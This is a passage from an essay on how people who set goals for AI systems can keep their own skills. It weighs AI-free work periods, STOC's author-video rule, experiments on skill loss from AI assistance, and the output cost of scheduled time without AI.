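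Longer and more regular shifts would help with some of this. Starbucks' former chief executive Laxman Narasimhan trained as a barista and worked half a day in a shop each month, though the company replaced him in 2024 after sales fell. Licensed nuclear supervisors, who must work shifts every quarter, have a better chance of seeing how problems build up. Even so, executives would probably learn more about pay and hours by combining their own shifts with records and interviews covering many workers.

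### Leaders who used to do the work

Organizations can also appoint goal-setters who already have years of experience doing the work. In *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance*, Amanda Goodall (2011) examined the careers of chief executives at American hospitals that a 2009 media ranking placed in the top 100 for cancer, digestive disorders or heart care. She found that hospitals led by doctors tended to have higher quality scores.

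A doctor may be better at judging whether a target for shorter hospital stays is safe, and at winning the trust of medical staff. But Goodall noted that her data could not show that doctors make better leaders. The best hospitals may attract or prefer doctors as chief executives. Teaching hospitals may be more likely to appoint a doctor, and also more likely to rank highly for other reasons. The ranking also drew partly on a hospital's reputation among doctors, who might favour hospitals run by doctors. A study of leading hospitals also can't show whether the same pattern holds in ordinary or failing ones.

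Doctors who become chief executives have usually proved themselves in a series of management posts, so their success may owe as much to ability and ambition as to years of treating patients. A fair test would compare similar hospitals that switched between a chief executive who was a doctor and one who wasn't, ideally for reasons unrelated to the hospital's performance, such as a retirement.

Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011) used a more objective measure of success in *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, a study of about 15,000 professional basketball games. Teams did better under coaches who had been star players. Selection is still a problem, since former stars may get offers from better teams or have qualities that would make them good coaches anyway. Many of these coaches had last played years before, so if the link is causal, experience may stay useful long after a person stops doing the work.

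That may be less true where the work changes quickly. The game a coach once played is still much the same, but a doctor who last treated patients twenty years ago may misjudge what a modern ward can do. Neither study distinguished leaders who still did some of the work from those who had stopped. Hospitals would be a good place to make that comparison, since some doctors still see patients after becoming executives.

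## Scheduled work without AI

Doctors who run hospitals can stay in practice by continuing to see a few patients. Similarly, people who direct AI systems can set aside time to work without AI. Proposals for how much time range from an hour a month to a day a week.

The motive for scheduling work without AI is fear of losing skill. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Scientific American, 2026) describes research that has already measured this loss in doctors who use AI to find precancerous growths. *ServiceNow's 'mind gym' gives employees a workout in critical thinking* (Dunham, 2026) cites an IBM survey of 8,800 employees, 60% of whom worried that AI was eroding their skills. They most often named critical thinking as the skill in decline.

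Few organisations seem to have made rules to address these worries. One of the firmest requirements in late 2026 came from a scientific conference, while employers mostly offered voluntary exercises or heard advice from consultants.

### Authors who must explain their own papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. For its June 2027 meeting, authors must submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the paper. AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important problems without understanding what they have written. STOC's organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that such authors would probably be unable to say why they had studied a problem or where the research should go next. The committee of 99 researchers that selects papers adopted the rule by vote.

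STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to give a talk about the paper on video. The speaker should explain why the problem matters, what the main ideas are and how the proof overcomes the difficulties. Authors may use AI for the research, the writing and the slides, so making the video is not strictly AI-free work. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers need not watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

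A researcher who chooses a problem and leaves the proof to AI is a goal-setter. The video tests whether that person understands the proof and can defend the choice of problem, which is closer to judging goals than anything in a pilot's licence test. The test is imperfect because an author could rehearse a script written by AI, reviewers cannot interrupt a recording with questions, and only one of several authors has to appear. The rule gives authors a reason to understand their work before they submit it, but it sets aside no time for practice. STOC calls its new policies experiments and plans to learn from them for later meetings.

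The rule takes up authors' and reviewers' time. STOC lists 1,665 submitted papers, so the videos could run to between 555 and 833 hours in total. Preparing them takes longer. Huiberts (2026), in *The STOC Video*, describes spending half a week on a polished video for an earlier meeting. If every video took that long, authors would spend more than 800 working weeks in total. Most videos should take far less time, because STOC does not ask for polish.

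### Voluntary exercises and proposals

No AI Fridays, an online campaign, asks software teams to turn off their AI assistants one day a week, write code by hand and read the documentation. Teams may still use automatic tools that comment on handwritten code, since people can learn from the comments. The campaign also suggests using the day to review choices the AI has made. This review may be the most useful part for a goal-setter, because it reveals the small decisions made during execution without anyone having to redo all the work.

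The campaign's page lists only one adopter, htmx, a free tool for building web pages. The page is half-joking, so htmx's adoption may not be a formal policy.

ServiceNow, a business software company, runs a training programme called a "mind gym". Its chief learning officer, Jayney Howson, told Dunham that people naturally take the easiest path, so the company has to put "purposeful barriers" in their way. The programme includes five-minute lessons based on rapid recall. Some exercises use AI. In one, managers rehearse a performance conversation with an AI version of an employee. Managers spent more than 1,500 hours on this exercise in one quarter, and about 93% repeated it. These figures suggest that managers find it worthwhile, but don't measure whether they handle real conversations better. The exercise is also closer to a simulator drill than to an AI-free period.

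In October 2026 the file-storage company Dropbox was considering memory exercises, attention training and puzzles, according to a Fast Company report relayed by the Russian radio station Kommersant FM. Dropbox executives had already been on retreats without phones or laptops. Such activities give people a rest from AI but no practice in their jobs, such as an engineer's work of finding out why a shared folder fails to update.

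Other proposals involve real work. Kommersant FM reports that partners at Boston Consulting Group recommend AI-free days, which they compare to school tests without a calculator. The newsletter article *AI Doesn’t Just Make You Worse. It Makes You Stop Trying*, from The Slow AI, suggests starting with one hour a month without AI. Anyone who finds that hour surprisingly hard learns that their ability has declined more than they thought.

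*Your employees are losing their minds to AI*, a blog post by the company Section, recommends making certain decisions each week without AI. This would give goal-setters practice in choosing, which is the main part of their job. But a manager who decides without AI may still know very little about the work the decision requires.

Unaided sessions would be harder to arrange in medicine, where mistakes can harm patients. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study of precancerous growths, told Scientific American that there was "no established solution" to the loss of skill. The doctors in that study had AI on some days and not on others, yet their unaided results got worse. This suggests that occasional work without AI may not be enough to preserve skill, although nobody had designed those days as practice. With X-rays and other scans, a hospital could ask doctors to record their own opinion before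 they see the AI's. The doctors would get practice, and patients would still benefit from both opinions.

### What the closest experiments tested

A direct test of AI-free periods would assign some teams to regular unaided practice, let others use AI throughout, and compare their unaided work months later. Two sets of experiments from 2026 come fairly close, but they tested people within minutes of using AI. They show what people may fail to learn while using AI, but not whether a weekly day without it would make up for that loss.

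In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 developers learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for the programming language Python that helps a program do several things at once. All of them had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested how well they could find errors, read code and explain the concepts.

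The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz. Anthropic's summary of the trial gives an average of 67% for the group without AI, but its chart shows about 65%, which fits better with the paper's reported gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. AI saved the developers only about two minutes on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

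In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questioned some readers' conclusion that the trial proves AI makes people slower and dumber. The trial does not prove this, because the AI group was no slower and the quiz covered only a library that participants had first used within the past hour. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, but Shen and Tamkin did not test whether they had lost any older skills. The trial is most relevant to people who direct work they have never done themselves. It measured how well participants understood the code but did not test whether they could choose a sensible goal for it.

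In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with 1,222 people, taking the AI away partway through a session. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, some with an assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

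| Final three problems, without AI | Solved by people who had used AI | Solved by people who never had it | Skipped by people who had used AI | Skipped by people who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could meet that cutoff by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

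Skill decay probably does not explain these results, because adults do not forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. The people without AI had just worked on a dozen problems by hand, so they were better practised. Losing the assistant unexpectedly may also have discouraged the others, who earned nothing extra for correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up over months of use.

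An employee who knows that Friday is AI-free may react differently from someone who loses AI help in the middle of a task. But if people do give up more easily when they first work without AI, a very short AI-free session could end before they adjust.

### Could better habits replace AI-free days?

Some participants used AI and still did well without it. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted those with AI by how they had used it:

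| Use of AI | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
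| Had AI repeatedly check and fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The seven who asked only about concepts wrote the code and fixed their errors themselves. They scored about as well as the developers without AI and finished about three minutes faster. In Liu's second experiment, people who used AI mainly for hints later solved 76% of the problems alone, almost the same share as people who had never had AI. Those who used it mainly to get answers solved 65%.

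Neither study assigned people to these ways of working, so the better performers may have been more curious or more able. Liu's groups had scored about the same on the test before the AI appeared, but that test had only three easy problems. Liu and colleagues also describe stronger evidence from a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025). High-school students who practised mathematics with AI later did worse without it, but a version designed to guide them towards the answer reduced the harm, so the design of the AI made a difference, not just the character of the person using it.

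Changing habits would also be a smaller sacrifice than giving up AI for a day, but it is hard to get people to keep to new habits. In Liu's second experiment, 61% of those with AI used it mainly to get answers and 27% mainly for hints. It is also easier for a manager to check whether a team has switched off its AI than whether its members are asking good questions. Liu and colleagues doubt that either remedy goes far enough. They call measures aimed at users, including AI that teaches through questions and limits on time spent with it, "band-aids" as long as people are still tempted to hand over their thinking to AI.

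Good habits may be harder to maintain with agents than with the chat assistants in these experiments. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, because people using them do not need to work out what to ask at each step. An engineer who sets an agent a goal and returns three hours later has few occasions to ask about concepts. A team could create one by borrowing STOC's rule and requiring engineers to explain the agent's code to a colleague before releasing it.

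An AI-free session shows people what they can still do alone, which better questions cannot do. Someone who always has hints available may never find out. A team could therefore use occasional AI-free sessions to check its members' skills, even if they use AI carefully every day.

Decision-makers who work by hand learn less about the AI than about the work. An engineer who writes code by hand on Fridays relearns how the program fits together and which parts break easily, which helps them judge whether a new feature is feasible. But the feature's cost now depends partly on what the AI agents do well and how often they fail, and the engineer can learn that only by working with them. Pilots likewise learn little about the automation from flying by hand.

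### How much output an AI-free period costs

Suppose that a person produces one unit of work a day without AI and *s* units with it. If a share *f* of their working time is AI-free, their average daily output falls from *s* to (1 − *f*)*s* + *f*. The difference is *f*(*s* − 1). Dividing this by *s* gives the share of output lost:

*f*(1 − 1/*s*)

The table shows the loss for three schedules, assuming a working month of 160 hours:

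| AI-free time | AI multiplies output by 1.25 | By 3 | By 5 | By 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour a month | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Half a day a week | 2% | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| One day a week | 4% | 13% | 16% | 18% |

Estimates of *s* vary widely. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Cui and colleagues (2024) in which AI raised developers' output at large software companies by 26.8%, so *s* was about 1.27. Anthropic found that AI can cut the time for some tasks by 80%, so *s* is 5 for those tasks. An engineer who directs several agents at once may gain more. However large *s* is, the share of output lost cannot exceed *f*, because people who produce almost nothing by hand on Fridays still keep their output from the other four days.

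"No AI Fridays" argues that if AI's gains are so big, a team should easily be able to go without it one day a week. This is partly right, because a team whose output AI multiplies by ten would still produce 8.2 times as much as it did before AI, even with that day off. But the more AI helps, the larger the share of possible output the team gives up, and the further it falls behind a team that uses AI every day.

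The formula assumes that people work as fast by hand as they did before AI. If their skills have already faded, they will produce less than one unit on an AI-free day and the loss will be larger. It also assumes that AI helps equally with everything. A team could reduce the loss by using its AI-free day for meetings and other work that AI does little to speed up, but then it would get less practice in the tasks it has handed over. The formula also leaves out the time people need to adjust when a task passes between them and a machine, and any later benefit from the practice.

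The loss can be much larger when other people are waiting for the unaided work. Suppose an engineer is writing code that would take two hours with AI and six by hand, and four colleagues cannot continue until it is ready. Working by hand takes the engineer four extra hours, but the colleagues could also lose up to sixteen hours between them. They would probably find something else to do for part of that time. If they direct agents that also need the code, those agents may sit idle too.

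Holding the AI-free day on the same date for the whole team would reduce this problem, because colleagues would also be working slowly and would be less likely to run out of things to do. But nobody would be working at full speed if something urgent came up. The team could agree to turn the AI back on in an emergency, though frequent emergencies would soon end the practice. Choosing work that nobody else needs that week would be safer, but it may teach a goal-setter less about the main project.

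### Rivals that never pause

A company with AI-free days has to compete with others that use AI every day. If AI triples output, a rival that uses it every day produces 15% more than a company with the same staff that goes without AI one day in five. Work that takes the rival twelve months would take the company with AI-free days almost fourteen. If AI multiplies output by ten, the rival produces 22% more. The gap could also grow over time, because a company that releases a product earlier can use the revenue to hire people or start on the next version.

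This argument is strongest if AI becomes so reliable that nobody needs to find its errors or judge its plans, because the pausing company will then have given up output to preserve a skill it no longer uses. If people still have to do these things, the rival's lead may last only until its staff miss a serious mistake. A company has to decide which outcome is more likely several years before it can find out, but it loses output immediately.

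Some employers instead require staff to spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). An employee there who wanted to work without AI on Fridays would have to make up the missed use on other days.

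A quota of this kind may produce less useful work than it appears to. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device company that told about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many stopped at almost exactly 200, and 31% of queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work. The company then halved the target, branch by branch. Queries fell by 30%, with repeated or irrelevant ones making up about 90% of the drop, and sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7%.

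Under the original quota, an employee could have kept one day a week free of AI by sending about 12 queries a day instead of 10 on the other days. The number of useful queries hardly changed, so the results do not show that using AI less improves anyone's work. But they do suggest that an employer can relax a quota without losing much, which would remove one obstacle to AI-free time.

Supporters of AI-free days can point to savings on AI bills. Bellamy (2026), in *Adobe, Amazon, and Atlassian are telling workers*, reports that all three companies were limiting AI use because of rising costs, and that one firm's bill had reached $15 million a month. If that firm used AI equally on every working day, one AI-free day in five would save it $3 million a month, unless staff moved their requests to the other four days.

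As long as AI is worth its price, these savings can offset only part of the lost output. If AI cost more than the extra work it produced was worth, the firm would do better to stop using it altogether. A firm that mainly wants to reduce its bill could cut the least valuable uses first, like the repeated queries at the medical-device company, and keep AI for the work where it helps most.

Scheduled work without AI may also reduce costly errors, since people who practise finding faults by hand may catch mistakes that a rival's staff would miss. Shen and Tamkin's quiz offers some indirect support, because developers who had worked without AI were better at finding errors in code. But the study did not examine whether these developers made fewer mistakes or caught more of them in later work. If AI triples output, the cost formula implies that a weekly AI-free day pays for itself only when the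 errors it prevents, together with any savings on AI, are worth at least 13% of the company's output. That is plausible for software that controls a medical device, where one fault could lead to a recall, but less so for a web page that the company can correct in minutes.

A monthly session is much easier to justify. Assuming the same tripling of output with AI, working one hour a month without it reduces output by about 0.4%, so preventing one serious fault every few years might be enough to make the session worthwhile. It is unclear whether one hour a month is enough practice to prevent any.

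A rule that applied to all competitors would remove most of the disadvantage, as the licensing rules do among nuclear plants. STOC's rule works this way within the conference, because an author who skips the video gains nothing over those who make one. Companies would find such a rule harder to arrange, because competitors who agreed to produce less could break competition law. The rule would probably have to come from a regulator or a professional body, and it might not bind firms in other countries.

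Someone would also have to enforce the rule. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The participants were strangers paid for a one-off task. Employees who see the point of the exercise may be more willing to cooperate, but they would also have deadlines and colleagues who might be cheating. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by switching to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens, but many employees would resent being recorded. STOC largely avoids the need for monitoring because it tests what authors can explain and lets them use AI for the rest.
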